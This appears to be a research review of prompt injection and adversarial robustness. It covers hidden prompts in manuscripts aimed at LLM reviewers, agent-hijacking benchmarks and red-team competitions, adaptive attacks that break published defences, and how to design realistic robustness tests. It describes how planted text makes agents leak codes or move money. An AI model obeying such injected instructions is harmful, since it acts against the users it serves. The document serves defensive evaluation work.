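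OWASP argues that the public count understates the risk because security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successes reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if few criminals had found the technique profitable. In either case, victims may not notice a $3 payment or know that hidden text caused it, which would also keep the count low. Records of how many attempts companies block, and how many get through, would help distinguish these explanations.

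### Hidden prompts in scientific manuscripts

Scientific journals and conferences ask other researchers to review a paper before accepting it. Some reviewers now use LLMs to help, with or without permission. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that authors had hidden instructions to these models in papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work before or during review. The instructions were in white or microscopic text that a person would not notice.

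Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers, one more than the newspaper had. Ten contained a short request for a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three outlined the desired review in detail, with major strengths to praise and only trivial weaknesses to mention. As on web pages, much of the wording was nearly identical, which suggests that authors had copied it from one another.

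The count is a minimum. Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites or in published papers, but authors can hide a prompt in the version they submit and remove it before making the paper public. Conference submissions are usually confidential, so outsiders cannot search them.

One author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the hidden text as a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because a fair trap would not benefit the author. A fair trap could, for example, make the model review a completely different paper, which would expose the reviewer without improving the score. Lin calls hiding such text a questionable research practice, a category for breaches of research ethics less serious than fabricating data.

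Controlled tests show that hidden prompts can have a large effect. Lin cites an experiment in which manipulation raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. Lin also cites a 98.6% success rate across different models, but does not explain what counted as a success. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that hidden instructions led several AI review systems to give higher ratings and list fewer weaknesses.

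The effect of a hidden prompt also depends on what the reviewer asks for. The hidden prompts did not change the output when Lin explicitly asked a model for a negative review or for critical comments. A reviewer who asks only for a general assessment may be easier to mislead.

Changing an AI-generated review is also only one step towards getting a paper accepted. The reviewer has to give the file to an LLM, the hidden text has to reach the model and change its answer, and the reviewer has to keep that answer. Suppose that each of three reviewers has a 20% chance of relying on an LLM and that the hidden text sways half of the resulting reviews (invented figures). The chance that it affects at least one review is then

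1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.5)³ ≈ 27%

An editor may still reject the paper. Lin reports no case in which a hidden prompt is known to have led to an acceptance.

Authors can also influence AI reviewers without hiding anything. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reworded abstracts without changing the science. This made the AI-generated reviews more favorable, even when the researchers knew nothing about the reviewing model. The success rate was above 50% for papers that the AI reviewer had first recommended rejecting. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes another study in which rewriting papers raised their scores by an average of 0.45 points.

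A scan for invisible text would not catch an abstract reworded to get a more favorable response from a model. Such rewording is also hard to forbid, because journals want authors to write clearly, and an editor cannot tell from the abstract alone whether its author meant to help human readers or influence the model.

### How journals and conferences responded

Rules on AI-assisted review differ between publishers. In July 2025, Elsevier banned it, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it. Lin cites a survey of 100 leading medical journals in which 46% prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed it under certain conditions and 22% gave no guidance. Bans are difficult to enforce. Lin also cites an estimate that AI had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the sentences in reviews for some AI conferences after ChatGPT's release.

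Starting with its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) officially adds an AI-generated review to the human reviews of every paper. The AI review contains no score, and senior committee members see it before the authors and other reviewers do. Running the AI review themselves lets the organisers choose the model, write its instructions and check files for hidden text beforehand. But authors can also be certain that an LLM will read their paper, so the conference depends more on those checks and on the people who make the final decision.

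Lin recommends that submission systems compare the text stored in a file with the text that software can read from an image of each page. Words that appear only in the stored version are probably hidden. This check should catch white or microscopic text whatever it says, so authors could not avoid it by rewording the prompt.

Journals could also use hidden text to detect AI-written reviews, applying the same idea as bot detection on websites. Lin proposes adding a harmless instruction to each manuscript that would make an LLM put an unusual character in its review. Some teachers already hide requests for odd words in assignments to catch students who submit AI-written essays.

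The mark has to be something a person would almost never write. If it appeared by chance in one human review in 10,000, a conference with 50,000 human reviews would wrongly flag about five of them. A reviewer could also avoid detection by removing the hidden text or rewriting the model's answer. The method also depends on models' vulnerability to instructions hidden in documents. A model trained to ignore such instructions will ignore the journal's harmless one too, and a model that points them out will alert the reviewer.

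## AI agents tested by attackers who adapt

Text hidden in an email or web page can make an AI agent act against its user, which security researchers call hijacking. In tests, agents that resist nearly every attack from a fixed list often fail when an attacker studies them and writes new attacks.

### How an agent test is built

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, introduced a test framework that researchers still use. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. Each test case combines three things:

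- a legitimate user task, such as counting the day's appointments
- untrusted content that the agent will read during the task, such as an email, with a slot for the attacker's text
- an attacker's goal, such as sending a security code to an outside address

The first version paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment.

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
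|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

When the agent finishes, ordinary code checks what changed in the simulated mailbox or bank account. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use an LLM as judge, because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

The framework reports the attack success rate and two measures of usefulness. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects despite an injection.

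The attack success rate alone would be misleading, since it is zero for an agent that refuses all work. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agent hijacking with jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker and the model should refuse. In a hijacking, the user has asked for something reasonable, so the agent has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the rest of the email or page.

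An agent can also seem secure because it isn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's task. In 2024, even the best models completed fewer than 66% of the user tasks with no attack. More capable models tended to be easier to hijack, partly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo therefore also gives the agent each attacker goal as an ordinary request, to check whether the agent can complete it.

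The attacks in the 2024 study succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and in 8% when a separate detector screened the content. They rarely worked when the attacker's goal was obviously sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code.

No single test has replaced AgentDojo, which has grown to more than 900 test cases. Researchers often pair it with the newer AgentDyn. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn's tasks as longer and more open-ended, with some third-party instructions that the agent should follow. An agent that ignores every instruction it finds would therefore do badly on AgentDyn. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says FrontierBreach is the only known benchmark to record a successful attack on the model Gemini 4 Carbon, but the company, a security firm, has a commercial interest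 in such results. Developers of leading models increasingly report results from competitions and from tests with attackers who adapt.

### The US government's hijacking evaluation

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, an early demonstration of how much the attacker matters. CAISI tested agents running the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's standard attacks.

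CAISI and the UK government's AI Security Institute organised a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. They developed new attacks on some of the Workspace tasks and tested them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest standard attack. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the environment an agent is working in.

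CAISI then examined five attacker goals, ranging from a harmless email to a ransom scheme. The average success rate was 57% with one try at each goal and 80% with 25.

If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed. The average of 80% therefore means that at least one goal stayed hard to achieve even after 25 attempts. CAISI recommends reporting results for each goal separately, partly for this reason and partly because some goals do more harm than others. For example, attacks that aimed to run a malicious program had a high success rate and were very dangerous, since running such a program can enable other attacks.

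The evaluation's percentages are for an old model, but the gap between 11% and 81% is still informative because the model and the type of task were the same and only the attacks changed.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. He et al. note that security researchers also use "adaptive" to describe an attacker who adjusts after each failure. Strong tests usually combine both.

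Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences this way. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. MetaSecAlign's developers, for instance, reported 2% on AgentDojo, and Data Sentinel's reported that it missed almost no attacks. The table shows the results against automated adaptive attacks.

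| Defence | General approach | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a computed protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
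| Protect AI Detector | Screens text with a separate model | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate model | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Screens text with a separate model | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Compares the agent's actions in two different runs | 95% |

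RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, and the other ten are mainly meant to stop prompt injection. The researchers followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. For example, PIGuard's 71% does not establish that it is better than MELON.

Testing a defense against a fixed list of attacks can be misleading. When Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard attacks against two defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, as few as 1% succeeded.

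The MELON defense depends partly on attackers not knowing how it works. An automated attack succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew the design and 76% of the time when the attacker didn't, so secrecy stopped some attacks but far too few to rely on.

The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the humans collectively broke every scenario. A scenario counted as broken if any contestant broke it, so the result doesn't show that a typical attacker would succeed.

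Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous resources. The attacks on detectors, for example, could use the detector's own confidence scores, which a real product might hide. Someone trying to collect $3 payments from passing agents may not put in that much effort. The study is strong evidence that these defences can be broken, but it does not measure how often criminals would break them.

The researchers acknowledge that detectors can still block crude attacks. Many of the injections that got through looked like routine office text, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many legitimate messages.

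### Large public competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs an online arena where people compete for money to break AI models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an early arena challenge that targeted agents and covered several kinds of misuse. A later competition focused on indirect prompt injection. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Edelman, Rando and colleagues analyse its results with researchers from CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers.

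In the competition, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Across 41 scenarios, the agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and every model failed at least once.

The 3.2% is a share of attempts, so it partly reflects how contestants worked. Someone who fails 199 times and then succeeds has a success rate of 0.5% but has still hijacked the agent. The average participant made almost 600 attempts. The share of scenarios in which contestants succeeded against each model, and how many tries they needed, would tell a user more about whether a determined attacker could hijack the agent.

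Some attack strategies worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, while attacks that had beaten weaker models transferred less well to more robust ones. Edelman and colleagues released 95 attacks that had worked on the model Qwen, none of which transferred to any closed model.

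If a test reuses old attacks that come from a weak model, a stronger model may pass only because the attacks were never hard enough. Every closed model in the competition would get a perfect score against those 95 attacks, although contestants had broken all of these models.

Contestants found far more successful attacks against some models than others, and CAISI reports that a model's capability did not consistently predict how many they found. The 2024 pattern, in which more capable models were easier to hijack, no longer holds in general.

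Gray Swan now repeats the competition to keep the attacks current. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a three-week contest with large prizes for attacking production agents, meaning the model and the software a customer would use with it. This is closer to a system-level test than attacking the model alone.

### What developers report about current models

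AI developers publish injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, shows how much the conditions matter. VentureBeat gives these results:

| Agent's work | Tries | Extra safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code in a restricted environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Operating a computer screen | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
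| Operating a computer screen | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Operating a computer screen | 200 | On | 57.1% |

All four figures are for the same model. Safeguards, the protections a developer adds around a model, can make a much larger difference than they did here. In a browser test, they cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.6 from 80.4% to 7.4%, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of results for Anthropic's models. For a later model, Mythos Preview, the rate was 0.7% without safeguards and zero with them.

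Claude Opus 5 did even better than Opus 4.6. The Decoder reports that no attack on it succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the true success rate could still be up to about 2.3%, by the same rule used for the silicone masks. In Gray Swan's test, attackers with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8.

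In August 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a success rate of about 0.05% for GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. Attacks succeeded at an average rate of 3.77% in OpenAI's indirect tests. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, which means that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded.

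The 2.0% for Opus 5 is the attack success rate when attackers get 15 tries, while the 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol is the share of individual attempts that succeed, so the two can't be compared directly. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, at least one of 15 tries would succeed about 44% of the time. This calculation doesn't show that Opus 5 is safer, because real tries are not independent and the two companies used different attacks and tasks.

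Even with the same number of attempts, the success rate depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per environment. Anthropic tested the browser version of Claude Opus 4.5 by giving an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment, and calculated the rate as the share of attempts that succeeded. If one attempt succeeded in every environment, that rate would be 1%, while the share of environments with a successful attack would be 100%.

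Jailbreak results cannot fill the gaps. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that comparison includes no rate for instructions hidden in a web page. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the percentages above do not apply to them.

### Thousands of attacks with few distinct ideas

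Developers also do adversarial training with the injections that an automated attacker finds. In November 2026, He and colleagues found that a bigger collection of successful attacks often did not give better protection.

Researchers ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. They retrained one copy of the model on each program's successful attacks and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither copy had been trained on.

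They repeated the experiment with a second model, Llama-8B, and with two training methods. One rewarded the agent for completing the user's task without doing what the attacker wanted. The other taught it to copy recorded examples of correct behaviour. The table shows how many of 40 test tasks the strongest of the three attacks succeeded on.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
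|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-8B, rewards | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, copying | 6 | 8 |

PISmith had the larger collection of attacks for both models but produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. Two of those three differences were only one or two tasks and could easily be chance. Zorz (2026) explains in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers also picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the rates are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that more attacks make training better, but it is weak evidence that they make it worse.

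He and colleagues suspect that the attack programs keep reusing a trick once it works. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so a program can satisfy them by rephrasing the same idea.

To test this, the researchers used an LLM to describe how each successful attack worked, then reduced the descriptions to a set of recurring strategies. They scored how well those strategies explained a separate group of attacks, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, even though it was still collecting attacks. PISmith's score stagnated or fell from early on. The scores are rough because an LLM assigned them.

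A simple calculation shows how a collection can be large and narrow at once. If pᵢ is the share of attacks that use strategy i, then

effective number of strategies = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

If a collection of attacks uses ten strategies equally often, the effective number of strategies is 10. If 910 of 1,000 attacks use one strategy and nine other strategies have ten attacks each, the effective number is about 1.2. An agent that learned to resist only the common strategy would block 91% of those 1,000 attacks but remain vulnerable to the other nine strategies.

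Testing has the same problem. A developer could truthfully report that an agent resisted 91% of 1,000 attacks even if it had learned to resist only one strategy. The number of distinct strategies is therefore as important to report as the number of attacks.

PIPETTE, a system from He and colleagues, rewards the attack program for finding successful strategies that its collection does not yet cover. Attackers that could revise their text about 250 times succeeded against PIPETTE's retrained agents on at most 10% of the 40 tasks. This is a large improvement, but the attacking model was small, and a stronger one might find more attacks that work.

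### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Every model in the competition that Edelman and colleagues analysed failed at least once, and OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Another approach is to assume that some injections will succeed and limit what the agent can do afterwards. One way to do this is to follow the computer security principle of least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its job requires. The US government's Federal Register (2026) lists this principle among the measures organisations have begun to apply to agents.

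The case for limits is strongest when an attacker can keep trying. If the attacker stops after the first success, then

expected loss = chance of at least one success × cost of a success

In an invented example, an agent can transfer up to £10,000 and resists 99% of injections. Over 100 independent tries, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the expected loss is about £6,300. Training that halves the failure rate reduces the expected loss to about £3,900. A transfer limit of £100 reduces it to £63 without improving the model.

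Ordinary software has to enforce the £100 cap. If the cap is only written in the agent's instructions, an injection may override it, as it could any other text there.

Limits can also separate abilities that are dangerous in combination. To steal private data, a hijacked agent needs access to the data and a way to send it out. Cross describes EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an injection to extract data without any action by the user. An agent that only sorts incoming mail could work without the ability to send messages or load outside addresses, and an injection could not add those abilities.

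AgentDojo's tasks show how such limits would affect an agent's usefulness. An agent that counts appointments only needs to read a calendar, so removing its access to outgoing email blocks the theft of a security code without affecting the task. An agent that pays bills is harder to restrict because it needs to transfer money, which is also what the attacker wants it to do. A list of approved recipients would help, but the agent would then have to ask before paying a new supplier.

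In another AgentDojo task, the agent must invite a colleague to Slack using the email address on her website. A rule against ever acting on information from an outside page would make this task impossible. In the travel tasks, the user wants the cheapest of the top-rated hotels and the attacker wants the most expensive one. Both bookings use the same tool, so only a price limit or a check by the user could distinguish them.

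Asking for approval before important actions keeps more of the agent's abilities, but takes up the user's time. If one request in 1,000 is malicious, the user has to approve 999 legitimate ones for each one that should be rejected, and may well stop reading the requests. Turning approval off can make a security flaw more serious. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw that let other browser extensions make Claude for Chrome read a user's email, documents and calendar. The security firm that found it rated it high severity by default, and critical if the user had switched on "Act without asking" mode.

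Some attacks can trick even an agent that can only read and answer questions into giving its user a false price or an undeserved recommendation. The main protections against these attacks are the model's own resistance and the user's judgement.

Training a model to resist attacks can also make it worse at ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks with no attack, Llama-8B completed 40.2% before He and colleagues retrained it on the two older collections, and between 15.5% and 29.9% afterwards, depending on the collection and method. PIPETTE avoided this loss on Qwen3-4B, which completed 61.9% of the tasks before training and 65.0% after.

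Permission limits are therefore the better first defence for an agent with one narrow job, because they barely reduce its usefulness and work even against attacks nobody has thought of. They help less with a general assistant, because people want it to read their messages, spend their money and deal with strangers, and each limit removes part of that.

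## Designing a robustness test that predicts behaviour in use

Many of the agent defences that adaptive attackers broke had passed their developers' own tests. A test is more likely to predict what happens in use if it starts from the product and the people who want to fool it. It can follow seven steps:

1. Name the harm.
2. Write the threat model.
3. Choose the system boundary, meaning how much of the product to test.
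4. Sample realistic conditions.
5. Let attackers adapt.
6. Report the uncertainty.
7. Monitor the product after release.

This example, including all its figures, is invented to show how the steps fit together. A parcel company charges £4 extra for next-day delivery and puts an orange label on each parcel whose sender has paid. At the depot, a model uses a camera above the conveyor belt to send parcels with the orange label to the express vans and the rest to the standard vans.

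### The harm and the attacker

The company is harmed when a standard parcel leaves on an express van. It loses £4, and if the van is full, a parcel whose sender paid for express may be left behind. An attack therefore succeeds only if the parcel gets onto the van, so a misread label alone does not count. Sending an express parcel as standard annoys customers, but no sender gains from it, so ordinary accuracy tests can cover that error.

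The harm also suggests a pass mark. If altering a parcel costs the sender 10p and works with probability p, cheating pays when

p × £4 > £0.10, or p > 2.5%

The company wants evidence that the true success rate is below 2.5%. At that level, repeated tries lose the sender money.

*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful example of the second step. It studies a fixed camera that counts cars on the street below. The attacker wants one car to go undetected and may put a single printed patch on its roof, but cannot alter the rest of the scene or redesign the patch once it is in place. The paper tests the defence against an attacker who knows nothing about it, to see what is practical, and against one who knows everything about it, to stress it most.

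The depot's threat model can be just as short:

- **Goal:** get standard parcels onto express vans.
- **Access:** the outside of the sender's own parcels, but not the camera or the belt.
- **Knowledge:** what the orange label looks like, and perhaps a similar model to practise on.
- **Feedback:** the delivery date, which shows a day later whether the trick worked.
- **Budget:** 10p a parcel, with hundreds of parcels a week for some businesses.

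This covers computed patterns, but also orange tape and old boxes that still carry a label from an earlier delivery.

### The system boundary

Suppose the model sends 30% of altered parcels to the express belt. At the van door, a worker scans each barcode to see which service the sender paid for, and this catches 90% of the wrong parcels. Only 3% of altered parcels then get through. But if staff skip the scan on one evening in five because they are busy, the rate is

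30% × (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100%) = 8.4%

Testing the model alone would give 30%, and testing the depot as its manual describes it would give 3%. To predict behaviour in use, the test has to cover the depot as people run it, including on busy evenings.

The test boundary should include timing too, because a correct answer is useless if it arrives after a parcel on a moving belt has passed the gate. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* describes tests on small robot cars in which delayed or dropped camera frames barely changed the steering commands but made the car slower to respond. A system can also behave differently over several seconds than it does on one image, as the memory for signs in commercial cars showed.

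### Realistic conditions

Some conditions are up to the attacker, such as where to stick the tape. Others are a matter of chance, such as the light when the parcel reaches the camera. A test should average over chance conditions, weighted by how often they occur, and then take the worst case over the attacker's choices:

success rate = largest value, over all designs a, of [ sum over conditions c of w(c) × s(a, c) ]

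Here w(c) is the share of parcels that meet condition c, and s(a, c) is how often design a works in it. Suppose 30% of parcels pass the camera by day and 70% at night:

| Design | Success by day | Success at night | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2% | 4.4% |
| B | 1% | 9% | 6.6% |

The figure to report is 6.6%, because a sender who learns from experience will settle on design B. Averaging the two designs would give 5.5%, which is too low. The 10% figure would be too high, because senders cannot choose when their parcels reach the belt.

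The test conditions should come from the site where the system will be used. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues note that every site has its own camera angle, height and lighting, and that labelled images from any one site are usually scarce. Their training sets had fewer than 1,000 images. The depot can record a few weeks of ordinary parcels, including crumpled, wet and badly placed ones.

The test also needs unaltered parcels for comparison, because the camera sometimes sends a standard parcel to the express belt even when nobody has altered it. Each run in the robot-car tests included five seconds of normal driving for comparison, before eight seconds of attack.

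### Overlays, reconstructed scenes and field trials

The easiest way to test a physical attack, such as a sticker, is to paste a picture of it into existing photographs. Software can rotate, shrink or darken the picture thousands of times, but the pasted pattern can stay clearly visible at angles where a real sticker would be foreshortened or partly hidden. In a field trial, testers attach a real sticker and photograph it. This is more realistic, but it is slow, hard to repeat exactly and sometimes dangerous.

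Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, try to combine the advantages of both. They photograph a real place from many positions and build a three-dimensional computer model of it. They then fix an adversarial patch to the surface of an object in the model and produce images from new viewpoints. The patch stays the same throughout, as a printed one would. The result is what they call an operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions in which the attack works:

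E = { θ : the attack succeeds under θ }

where θ describes the camera's position, direction and lens settings.

To check AdvScene, researchers printed patches, attached them to seven objects, including a stop sign, a book and an envelope, and took about 305 photographs of each object. They then produced matching images with AdvScene and with an overlay. The table shows how often the patch made a classifier give the attacker's chosen answer.

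| Distance | Angle from straight on | Printed patch | AdvScene | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
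| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

The overlay's worst error was at close range and a steep angle, where it predicted that the patch would succeed 60% of the time, but the real patch almost never worked. AdvScene predicted this case correctly. Its overall success rate was within a percentage point of the real one, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Beyond three metres, it overestimated the success rate by 15 to 17 percentage points, and the overlay's underestimates were closer. Yuan and Zhang therefore rely mainly on results from short and medium distances.

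They then tested 87 scenes with 2,457 views each, changing one factor at a time. Attacks usually worked best near the view used to design them and weakened as the camera moved away from it. For roadside signs, the range of views where attacks worked was lopsided, because a car passes a sign on one side only. Changing one factor at a time is efficient, but it can miss combinations, such as a parcel that is both tilted and at the edge of the picture.

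A difficult view can also make a model fail without any patch. For attacks that only need the model to miss an object or give some wrong answer, Yuan and Zhang therefore subtract the failure rate on clean images:

attack gain = success rate with the patch − failure rate without it

| Method | Realism | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital overlay | Low, especially at steep angles | High | Low |
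| Reconstructed scene | Real place and viewpoints, but no weather, motion blur or changing light | High for viewpoint | Moderate, with new photographs for each place |
| Field trial | High | Low, since light and position vary | High for each image |

Some tests compromise between these methods. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) tested patches meant to hide people from a detector by showing them on a screen next to life-sized cardboard figures. This kept the pose and position the same for every patch and avoided reprinting. Because a screen gives off its own light, a final test still needs the printed patch.

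The depot's camera is less than three metres above the belt, and AdvScene was most accurate within that range. The testers can use a reconstructed belt to find promising designs and the angles at which they work. They still need to test real parcels, because belts cause motion blur, which the reconstruction leaves out. A field trial in a depot is much cheaper and safer than one on a road.

### How image defences came to look stronger than they were

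The fifth step, letting attackers adapt, comes largely from experience with defences for image classifiers. Most strong attacks on these models use the gradient to choose how to change the input. A defence can make the gradient useless for this, so that a standard attack fails and the model looks robust even though the inputs that fool it still exist.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference whose inventors claimed robustness against white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Some included a step with no usable gradient, some added randomness so that the gradient kept changing, and some used such long chains of calculation that the gradient became too small or too large to be useful.

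The researchers got around each obstacle by replacing the awkward step with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient, averaging over many random draws, or restating the problem to avoid the long chain. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, within the limits each original paper had set for the attacker. Four of the seven, tested on their own, were left with 0% accuracy. The two defences that did not depend on spoiled gradients both used adversarial training, and they kept 47% and 15% accuracy.

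Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats one that takes many steps | More steps should find better inputs |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can |
| Random changes fool the model where the attack failed | A directed search should do better than chance |
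| Allowing larger changes does not help the attacker | The larger set includes all the smaller changes |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the change | The attacker could replace the whole image |

Carlini and colleagues' 2019 checklist turned these signs into routine checks. It also includes releasing the code and trained models. Athalye's team had spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

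Another item on the checklist concerns how to combine several attacks. Suppose three attacks each fool a model on 40% of images. It is tempting to report 60% robust accuracy, but if the attacks fool different images, the model may have no image on which it resists all three. The right score counts an image only if the model withstands every attack on it:

robust accuracy = share of images for which the model is right under all the attacks tried

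Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could still satisfy every item on their list, and that testers have to think about how to break the particular defence they are testing.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) that even researchers who tried to follow the checklist could overestimate robustness. They attributed this to the need to tune attacks by hand for each new defence. Their alternative, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Three use the model's gradients, and the fourth only queries the model, so it can succeed when gradients are misleading.

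One of the problems they fixed comes from overconfidence. A common attack tries to raise the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. If p is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient becomes zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the model's raw scores by a large number pushes p towards 1 without changing a single decision, so a model can seem robust just because its scores are large. For a correctly classified image, one of AutoAttack's methods instead tries to shrink the ratio

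(z₁ − z₂) ÷ (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the model's three highest raw scores. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not a definitive one.

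RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a tailored attack if that lowers accuracy further. The table shows some of its entries as of April 2026 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Under best known attack |
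|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model, from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| Leading model with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Neural ODE defence, 2021 | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, 2020 | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| No defence | 94.78% | 0% | 0% |

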